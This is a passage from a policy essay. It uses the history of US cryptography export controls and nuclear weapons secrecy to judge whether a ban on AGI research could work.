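Inman wanted a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The internal NSA history describes his proposal as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and President Carter's administration wanted to loosen Pentagon control over anything that affected individual rights or academic freedom.

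The existing rules were also weak. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms regulations to publications was unconstitutional (Foley 2019, *Regulating Contested Reality*). Inman said publicly that his own concern was that the government had too little power over civilian cryptography.

He settled for asking researchers to cooperate. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group of nine people, including the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers and recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody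 had to submit a paper or follow the advice. Davida, the only dissenter, argued that it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge about actual systems, and that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory.

Researchers had submitted 25 papers by March 1982, according to Foley, and about 46 by the time Wallerstein wrote later that year. The NSA thought that two of the 46 had implications for national security, and resolved both cases with the authors to everyone's satisfaction. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the agency went on to ask for only a few changes and that there seemed to be no lasting chilling effect on research. It describes the procedure as still in effect in 1996, but Inman remembered it lasting about a decade and then falling apart as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

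The scheme ran in unusually good conditions. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them knew each other, and together they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also had the expertise to judge those papers. An agency might have the expertise to judge AI papers too, but AI research has none of the other advantages, since thousands of people publish far more papers than any agency could read closely.

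The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might be published without review. This is the main weakness of any voluntary review, because most authors lose little by showing the government a routine paper, but the author of a major discovery has the strongest reason to publish quickly. Hellman made a similar point about compulsory rules, predicting that researchers would give a hundred talks on their work before submitting it for publication.

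There is little doubt that the attempt to control publication failed. Diffie and fellow researcher Susan Landau call it "a dramatic failure" in their history of the controls. But the consequences were milder than the NSA had feared. Inman later said that foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, so less of the traffic his agency wanted to read became unreadable. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Most of the world kept communicating without encryption, even though open publication had spread the knowledge of how to do it.

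### Encryption as a munition

The government could do little about Americans writing about cryptography, but it could stop American companies from selling it abroad. Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that export law treated nearly all encryption as a munition, so each export needed its own licence from the State Department, which took the NSA's advice. An application had to identify the final customer, whom a company selling through dealers often did not know, and approval could take months. Officials did not have to consider whether a foreign buyer could get the same product elsewhere, although they did consider this for civilian goods with military uses, such as aircraft.

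As businesses began to need encryption, officials used key length to distinguish civilian systems from military ones. They could not distinguish them by their mathematics, because a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and an attacker with no better method has to try the possible keys one by one. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

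In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, the company that sold the RSA method, agreed on quick approval for products with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. DES used 56-bit keys, which would take the same computer 65,536 (2^16) times as long to search, or about 5,500 years.

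Even a 40-bit limit was a concession by the NSA, whose listening equipment had only a fraction of a second to identify messages worth recording. When few people encrypt, encryption itself marks a message as interesting, but encrypting even a small percentage of the world's traffic, however weakly, would overwhelm this sorting. The agency therefore cared about how many people used encryption as well as how strong it was. It could benefit from controls that a determined person could easily evade, as long as most people did not bother.

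The 1992 agreement covered two algorithms, RC2 and RC4, which RSA Data Security kept as trade secrets. In September 1994 someone anonymously posted source code for RC4 to an internet mailing list. Programmers with licensed copies of RC4 ran both versions on the same inputs and found that the outputs matched. A single leak ended about seven years of secrecy, partly because anyone with a licensed copy could confirm that the code was genuine.

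### Pretty Good Privacy

The controls depended on officials being able to identify and punish the company that made the software. But in 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an individual programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. It combined several well-known methods and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed.

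Zimmermann's program, PGP, was uploaded only to sites inside the United States but soon reached users abroad (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*). The Justice Department investigated him for three years for possible export violations, and a grand jury in San Jose considered the case before prosecutors dropped it without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect they dropped it partly because MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. Anyone abroad could buy the book and scan it to get the program, and the government did not try to stop the sale.

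Even if prosecutors had convicted Zimmermann, they could not have recalled the copies. Punishing him could still have deterred other programmers, and the investigation may have deterred some. But such a threat has to deter every programmer, because one who ignores it can make the program available to everybody.

### Is source code speech?

The legal distinction between a book and a disk led to three lawsuits over whether source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech under the First Amendment. If it does, requiring people to get a licence before publishing it may be a "prior restraint", which American courts rarely accept.

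In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk of source code printed in the book. The department allowed the book but refused the disk. A federal court in Washington dismissed Karn's challenge in 1996, holding that the government was regulating the disk because it would make encryption easier for foreign intelligence targets, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. Karn later applied for a licence under new rules, was refused and went back to court. By January 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the court had ordered a hearing on whether the disk and the printed code differed in any way that mattered to someone who wanted a working encryption system.

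Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption algorithm online. A federal court in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence merely by citing national security or foreign policy, had no firm deadline, and faced no review by a judge. The dissenting judge thought source code was closer to conduct than to speech, because the overwhelming majority of people use it to protect their messages, not to express anything.

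That appeal ruling set no precedent, although it is often treated as the point at which code became speech in American law. The court withdrew it in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The larger panel never heard the case, and in January 2000 the court returned it to the original three judges to reconsider in light of new export rules. In February the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein he could post his code. Diffie and Landau report that the government then had the case declared moot, meaning no live dispute remained.

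Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials told him that he needed export licences for the programs but not for a textbook chapter that contained encryption code. In 1998 a district court ruled against him, holding that source code is "inherently functional". The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The appeals court did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to the district court to consider the revised version. It accepted that national security might justify regulating code if the government could show that the harm was real and that the regulation would reduce it.

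As of January 2001, only one of the three cases, Junger's, had an appeals court ruling in force that source code is protected speech. None had one in force that the export controls were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had not considered either question. The lawsuits pressured the government, but it changed the rules before any court forced it to.

### Clipper and the retreat

While it defended the export limits, the government tried to change which encryption people used. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. It used an 80-bit algorithm that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could get both halves and listen to the calls.

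Adoption of Clipper was voluntary, and only two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were favourable. The government made it an official standard in February 1994, but it had few buyers. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could get around the part of the system that gave the police access while keeping the encryption. The administration moved on to plans in which private companies would hold the spare keys, and it offered looser export rules to companies that cooperated.

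A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the federal government, undermined this strategy in 1996. Congress had asked for the study, and 13 of the panel's 16 members had security clearances, so officials could not easily claim that the panel lacked the relevant facts. The panel concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that the government should allow the export of DES. It also judged that widespread private use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run". Yet it recommended relaxing the export controls gradually rather than abolishing them. The panel evidently thought that controlling the pace of an inevitable change could still be worthwhile.

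Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling the products that American companies could not. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES. It also describes Brokat, a German company that grew from almost nothing to 250 employees in about four years. Brokat sold German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers, and it took half of the European market for internet banking software.

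Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the 1999 survey. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, confirm that the dispute over export controls prompted the 1999 survey. Its researchers listed the products in an appendix, so others could check the count. The survey establishes that a foreign buyer who wanted strong encryption could find some. But since it did not count how many people used the products, it does not establish that the controls had failed to reduce the amount of encryption in use, which was what mattered to the NSA.

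The government retreated in stages.

| When the rule took effect | What companies could export under the general rules |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits |
| End of 1996 | Keys of up to 56 bits, for two years, if the company promised to develop a way to recover keys; any length with key recovery built in |
| End of 1998 | Keys of up to 56 bits after one government review, without that promise |
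| January 2000 | Keys of any length in retail products after one government review, except to seven countries |

Exceptions for banks and some other customers allowed stronger products earlier. The 1996 change also moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses.

Diffie and Landau attribute most of the retreat to the internet, which created a commercial demand for encryption and made it harder to stop software at a border. Open-source software, which volunteers in many countries write and share freely, made control harder still, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system that had been exported without it. Allies had also become less cooperative. In 1998 the United States persuaded 32 other countries to agree on a common threshold for controlling mass-market encryption, but soon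 afterwards details emerged of Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications. This gave European governments a reason to want strong encryption as protection against American surveillance.

A bill to remove most of the controls gained 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half its members. It had passed five committees and was heading for a vote when the administration announced in September 1999 that it would make similar changes itself. By making them voluntarily, the administration kept its legal power to control encryption. The new rules still restricted sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment for large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. According to Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, the NSA approved the changes.

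### How much the export controls achieved

No law limited the encryption Americans could use at home, but the export controls led many companies to sell weak encryption, or none, to domestic and foreign customers alike. Diffie and Landau give three reasons. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Encryption works best when engineers build it into a product from the start, so a company could not easily add it later for domestic customers. And selling a strong version at home alongside a weak one abroad cost more and made it clear to foreign customers that they were getting something inferior.

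The effect of export controls on encryption within the United States was at least partly deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes the administration as using the controls to influence which encryption was available at home. A handful of large companies supplied much of the world's software, so officials could affect millions of users by regulating a few sellers.

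Diffie and Landau opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, which was subject to them, so they had some reason to stress the harm to American customers. But the government's own findings partly support their account. According to Hoffman and colleagues, a 1996 joint study of the software market by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software.

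The size of the effect is less certain, because nobody has measured how much encryption people would have used without the controls. Inman recalled little demand, which suggests that many people would have gone without encryption anyway. Diffie and Landau themselves note that encryption was also difficult to build into communication systems, and that a company had to pay for it in advance, although it was of little use until most other people had it too.

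Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. For much of that time, however, almost nobody outside governments wanted encryption. Once businesses began to want it, the controls lasted about a decade. A ban on AGI would face strong commercial demand from its first day, so the last ten years of the encryption controls are a better guide to how it would fare than the first forty.

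The controls also had an easier task than a ban on AGI would. The NSA benefited from every message left unencrypted, so a policy that reached 90 per cent of users was nearly as good as one that reached them all. If the aim is to stop anyone from building AGI, a policy that stops 90 per cent of developers may only delay it, though a delay can still be valuable. Almost 23 years passed between the first description of RSA in 1977 and the rules that let American companies export strong encryption freely, although the controls were responsible for only part of that time.

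### FREAK and Logjam

The weak encryption that companies built for export stayed in some products long after the law changed. When a web browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s some companies added an "export-grade" mode to their software so it could communicate with versions sold abroad. Most engineers stopped using this mode after 2000, but many did not remove it. Kehl and colleagues report that researchers found two ways to exploit it in 2015.

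The first attack, announced in March, was called FREAK, short for "Factoring attack on RSA-EXPORT Keys". An attacker who controls part of the connection, such as a public wireless network, requests the export-grade mode while the browser and the website are choosing an encryption method. The website replies with an RSA key of only 512 bits. (RSA keys have to be much longer than DES keys to be equally secure, because factoring a number is far quicker than trying every possible key.) A browser with the flaw accepts the weak key, although it never requested one. Factoring a 512-bit number took enormous effort in the 1990s, but only hours by 2015. Once the attacker has factored the key, they can read the connection and steal passwords. The flaw affected Android and Apple devices and hundreds of thousands of websites, possibly millions.

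In May researchers announced Logjam, which also forces a connection down to export-grade strength. It attacks Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. Unlike FREAK, which needed faulty software, Logjam relies on a weakness in the rules that browsers and websites follow.

Kehl and colleagues treat both attacks as a warning against weakening encryption by law. The weak encryption left Americans as well as foreigners exposed 15 years after the government had given up the policy. But the attacks are also evidence that the export controls had changed what companies built. Engineers had written the weak modes only because the law required them, and enough had done so that the modes were still common when the attacks were found.

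### What carries over to AI algorithms

Encryption was hard to control because its algorithms were small. A description of RSA fits on a page, and all of PGP fit in a book. The central ideas behind an AI system can be just as brief, and the code that implements them is easy to copy. But the complete method is larger, and some of it, such as how to deal with training runs that go wrong, may be tacit knowledge that people gain only through practice. Someone who steals or downloads finished weights avoids most of that difficulty.

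The legal obstacles to controlling publication in the United States also apply to AGI algorithms. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning in Junger's case was about source code in general, so it seems to protect code for training a neural network as much as code for encryption. It might not protect weights, since programmers do not use them to explain ideas to each other. The court also allowed for regulation that prevents a real harm, and a government would presumably argue that AGI is more dangerous than encryption.

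Industry wants AI even more than it wanted encryption in the 1990s, and companies will probably again resist rules that cost them foreign sales. But the politics might differ. The United States restricted encryption largely to protect its own ability to eavesdrop on other countries, which gave those countries good reason not to cooperate. If governments came to believe that AGI would endanger all of them, each would have its own reason to enforce a ban, although each might still be tempted to cheat.

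Foreign knowledge of cryptography was a problem for the American controls almost from the beginning. Britain's GCHQ had discovered public-key cryptography before any American academic, Swiss researchers designed a strong 128-bit cipher, and the United States itself had published DES. Published AI methods are also available abroad, but a method that a company has kept secret may not be until someone leaks it or discovers it independently.

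The greatest difference between encryption and AGI is in how easily someone can test and use an algorithm. A programmer who read about RSA in 1977 could try it on an ordinary computer, see at once whether it worked and start encrypting messages. Programmers who received the leaked RC4 code only had to compare a few outputs to confirm that they had everything RSA Data Security's customers were paying for. Someone who obtained an algorithm for AGI could run small experiments, but those might not show whether it would work at full scale. To find out, or to use it, they would have to train the system, which may take scarce chips that a government could restrict. The government couldn't restrict encryption this way, because every computer it allowed people to own could run the forbidden programs.

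## Did secrecy stop the spread of nuclear weapons?

Anyone with a computer could use a published encryption algorithm, but building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material as well as knowledge. Fissile material here means uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which is slow and expensive to make. Governments tried to stop both the knowledge and the material from spreading, so the two kinds of control can be compared. The controls on knowledge were probably the strictest that any democracy has placed on science.

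### Szilard's campaign

Physicists, rather than governments, made the first attempt to keep nuclear research secret. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in England, began in 1933 to look for a nucleus that would emit two particles when one struck it. Each of those could then strike another nucleus, producing a chain reaction. Szilard patented his ideas, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. The leading British physicists were unimpressed, because they found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

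In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. When Szilard raised the need for secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that each split would release enough neutrons.

Szilard then wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group he believed was working on the same problem. In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled proposing that nobody publish if fission released neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard suggested that some restriction might be necessary and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on one. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Joliot-Curie and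 his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard's groups at Columbia had independently found the same thing by the middle of March. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to delay them. Over the next few weeks Szilard and his friends persuaded a rival laboratory in Washington, the editor of the *Physical Review* and two prominent British physicists to support secrecy. Niels Bohr doubted that it was feasible but agreed. Under the plan, authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts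 privately.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban to ask whether Joliot-Curie would join in withholding results. The French answered that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because the American press had already reported that the Washington laboratory had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard replied that those neutrons were a harmless by-product and that the laboratory had since promised to cooperate, but Joliot-Curie still published.

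*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the American government's official account of 1945, attributes the French refusal to stop publishing to a letter that had already appeared in the *Physical Review*. Weart, who had access to Joliot-Curie's papers and interviewed Kowarski, finds several more reasons. The French could not believe that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible supporters were two refugees. They feared that being beaten to publication could lose them the funding they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

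In April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons; the true figure is about 2.5. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart thinks the campaign came very close to success. Only the groups in Paris and New York were doing this experiment, so a handful of people could briefly have kept the result secret. But the two groups had obtained it within weeks of each other, and German physicists already knew about fission, so the pact would probably have gained only a delay of uncertain length.

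### A measurement that Germany got wrong

Secrecy achieved more in 1940. Most nuclear reactor designs need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret.

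German scientists made their own measurement later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Soviet, French and British researchers also neglected carbon for a time. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is speculative, since Germany would still have needed a very large industrial effort to turn a working reactor into a bomb. But the episode is a good counterexample to the idea that separate groups will reliably find the same thing, because the Germans measured the right property and got the wrong answer. Fermi and Anderson's result would have given them a reason to check.

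In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton University worked out that a reactor would convert common uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that should also be fissionable. He had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to withhold his paper. In June, however, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with fission reported the first step of the process in the *Physical Review*. Researchers as far away as Britain protested the publication.

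By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had begun asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The editors agreed, though no law required it, and within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on the subject. France was collapsing under the German invasion, and physicists who had objected to secrecy six months earlier now accepted it.

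### Flerov and the empty journals

The censorship was so thorough that it attracted attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through scientific journals for new work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project.

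Flerov was right about the Americans and the British, but his letter may not have made much difference. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, attributes the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports that began arriving soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Spies would probably have alerted Stalin even if American physicists had filled the journals with harmless papers. But Flerov had no access to spies, and he reached the same conclusion in a library by noticing that papers were missing. A government that suddenly stopped publication in one area of AI research would risk giving foreign researchers the same clue.

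### Secret from birth

After the war Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which a new version of the act in 1954 defined as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of fissile material, and on its use to generate energy, except data the government has specifically released. On the usual reading, the act makes weapons information secret as soon as it exists, without an official having to classify it, even if someone works it out at home from library books. Admiral Inman later wanted to copy this law for cryptography.

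The law was passed after much of the knowledge had spread. The government had put Smyth's report on sale within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, had given the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, roughly followed that design.

Alex Wellerstein, author of *Restricted Data*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, thinks people misunderstand the value of Fuchs's information. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), he explained that Soviet scientists used it to coordinate their research, check their own results and set a goal, not as a blueprint. He contrasts nuclear weapons with computer viruses because the written code of a virus is already the finished weapon, while written facts about plutonium are useful only to people with the skills, factories and materials to apply them.

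### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tried to find out how much a country could learn about bomb design without any secrets. It named the project after the "Nth country", analysts' term for the unknown country that would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes secret government records, has collected what officials have released about the project.

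Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive yield, so that even a few would strengthen a small country's position abroad. They could read only open literature, but they could use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions couldn't give anything away. The laboratory still gave them high-level security clearances, because anything they designed would be classified immediately.

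They could choose between two kinds of bomb. A gun-type weapon, like the one that destroyed Hiroshima, fires one piece of uranium into another. An implosion weapon uses ordinary explosives to squeeze plutonium until a chain reaction starts. They chose implosion because it was more efficient, offered more room for later development, and interested them more as a problem. They said they could have finished a gun-type design much sooner.

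The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three, although the physicists spent only about three person-years on it. Their final design was detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. The bomb was too large for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck. In April 1967 experts judged on paper how the design would perform, in what was called a "hypothetical test". Dobson later recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

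This is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep the basic design from a competent government, although the experiment had limits. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the scientists of the 1940s, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Much of the official evaluation is still secret, so outsiders cannot check how confident the experts were. In *Weekly Document 8* (2012), Wellerstein points out that the team did not build a bomb in any meaningful sense, because they produced no fissile material, shaped no explosives and assembled no device.

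The design had taken three people, but by the project's own estimates, producing the plutonium would take far more. To make 50 kilograms, a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process the fuel, which would cost about $60 million in the money of the time. Running them would take several hundred people and roughly $10 million a year.

### The hydrogen bomb

Dobson and his colleagues saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which supplies much of its energy. American scientists spent years on a design that did not work. In early 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found one that did, in which energy from a fission bomb compresses a separate second stage containing the fusion fuel. Their design was among the most closely guarded ideas in the world, but four other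 countries soon had it too.

| Country | First fission test | First successful full-scale two-stage test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

Historians cannot be sure how independent these discoveries were. Fuchs told the Soviet Union about early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but British police arrested him in 1950, a year before Ulam and Teller's breakthrough. Soviet scientists may have learned something from the fallout of American tests. Several British designers had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, during the war. In 1967, a British official reportedly told the French which of their ideas was right. There is no firm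 public evidence that anyone gave the design to China, which was the fastest of the five.

Even without leaks, every country that developed a hydrogen bomb after the United States knew that one could be built, so its scientists could keep searching after a failure without worrying that no working design existed. A government cannot easily keep this secret, because other countries can detect a large test.

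### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, figured out roughly how the hydrogen bomb works. He said that everything in his article for the magazine *The Progressive* came from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy argued that the article still contained Restricted Data and asked a federal court to block its publication.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and granted a longer injunction later that month. According to Middle Tennessee State University's summary of the case, Warren acknowledged that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, but he thought that a mistake in the other direction "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

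This was a considerable victory for the government, because American judges had been unwilling to block the publication of military secrets in the Pentagon Papers case eight years earlier. The victory lasted about six months. During the magazine's appeal, other people published similar information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

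The government's lawsuit may also have confirmed that Morland was right. A reviewer of Wellerstein's book asks in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Physics Today) whether officials leaked the secret themselves by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. Yet no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. A country would have needed fission bombs before it could use the article, and by then it would have had its own weapons scientists.

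### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are generally thought to be nine: the five in the table, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), estimates that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and notes that they abandoned most of them.

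Secrecy explains little about how nuclear weapons spread. Wellerstein told D'Agostino in an interview that nuclear programmes usually didn't succeed or fail because they had or lacked written information. He considers politics, expense, treaties, allies, enemies and sabotage more important. He thinks the best argument for secrecy is that it might make a programme slower or more expensive, which would give diplomats more time. He finds this argument reasonable but hard to prove.

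Fissile material is a much greater obstacle. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, and separating it takes either a huge plant or thousands of precisely made centrifuges. Making plutonium requires a reactor and a chemical plant that can handle extremely radioactive fuel. Sandberg concludes in *Differential Technology Development* that governments could not keep the general "nuclear secrets" secret, but could restrict raw materials, processes and key components. He also finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure.

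Libya is a good test of whether information or material matters more. It bought centrifuge equipment and documents describing a nuclear warhead from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but the documents were of little use because Libya could not make the equipment work. It never enriched enough uranium for a bomb, and it gave up its programme in 2003.

But scarce material cannot be the whole explanation, because some countries that have it, or could easily get it, have no bomb. Japan owns tonnes of separated plutonium and has more than enough engineers. Its restraint must come from its politics, its treaty commitments and the American promise to defend it. South Korea, which depended on the United States for protection, abandoned a weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure. Sandberg thinks that political pressure has done more than legal restrictions to maintain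 the non-proliferation system.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Inspectors can check this political promise because uranium and plutonium are physical materials that can be weighed and counted. They could not measure people's understanding of implosion in the same way, which is one reason to doubt that inspectors could police AI research by looking at ideas alone. Inspection has also failed at times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

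Fissile material has also become easier to make since 1945, though it is still hard. Centrifuge plants use far less electricity than the older method of enrichment and are easier to hide. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistan bought many of the components from European companies. Controls that depend on scarcity have to adapt as manufacturing improves.

### Could anyone uninvent nuclear weapons?

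In their 1995 article "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could, in a sense, uninvent the bomb, which people often say is impossible. Drawing on interviews with weapons designers, they found that designers depended heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that written descriptions do not convey, because even the best computer models only approximated a nuclear explosion. A new designer needed years beside experienced colleagues to learn when to trust the calculations.

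If countries stopped designing nuclear weapons, the experienced designers would eventually retire and die without successors. The documents would survive, but people who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of the craft. MacKenzie and Spinardi supported this with the history of early weapons programmes. The Soviet Union had detailed information from Fuchs and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but both still needed years to build a bomb.

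Frank held a similar view of what a foreign power could gain from stolen plans. In a briefing that the National Security Archive quotes, he said most technical people would think that transferring "knowledge and understanding" is much harder than handing over blueprints.

The Nth Country Experiment is the obvious objection to the view that nuclear weapons depend on experienced designers' judgement. Three newcomers, cut off from such designers, produced a design that experts considered good. One can answer that they never had to make it work, which is where practical skill matters most. But a gun-type bomb needs less of that skill, and the United States used one on Hiroshima without having tested the design. If designers' judgement were lost, countries might therefore be unable to build compact, reliable, high-yield weapons but still be able to build crude ones.

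Reinvention would probably also be easier than invention. Everyone would know that the bomb works, computers have improved enormously since 1945, and industries that handle explosives and reactor fuel would preserve many of the relevant skills. The weapons programmes of the 1940s and 1950s may also be a poor guide to how long reinvention would take, because much of their time went into building reactors and enrichment plants rather than learning to design weapons. Uninvention is best seen as a way to lengthen the time between deciding to build a bomb and having one. That extra time could be valuable if other countries noticed and responded, but it would not last unless something stopped people from relearning how to build bombs.

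### Owning the bomb and building the first one

The hydrogen bomb is the best nuclear evidence that people build what they understand. All five countries that tested fission bombs before 1970 later built hydrogen bombs, despite secrecy, expense and technical failures. They all had fissile material and governments that wanted the weapon. The evidence therefore covers only countries that met those conditions, and it supports premise 3 of the inevitability argument much better than premise 4.

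Most countries still have no nuclear weapons, even though competent physicists could have learned the basic design of a fission bomb from a library by 1967. This is evidence against premise 4. Some governments never wanted a bomb, and allies or rivals dissuaded others. But because a bomb requires fissile material, other governments could monitor, restrict and bargain over that material long after the idea had spread. They might be able to do the same with advanced chips for AGI.

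Like the export controls on encryption, non-proliferation has had an easier task than a ban on AGI would. It began after several countries had already built the bomb, and it has limited how many more would do so. Four more countries have built one in half a century, which is a fair success by that standard. The countries that enforced non-proliferation also kept their own bombs. In 1946 the United States did propose putting dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under the control of an international authority, and offered to give up its own weapons once that control was in place. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, rejected the plan.

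## Which technologies were understood and not built?

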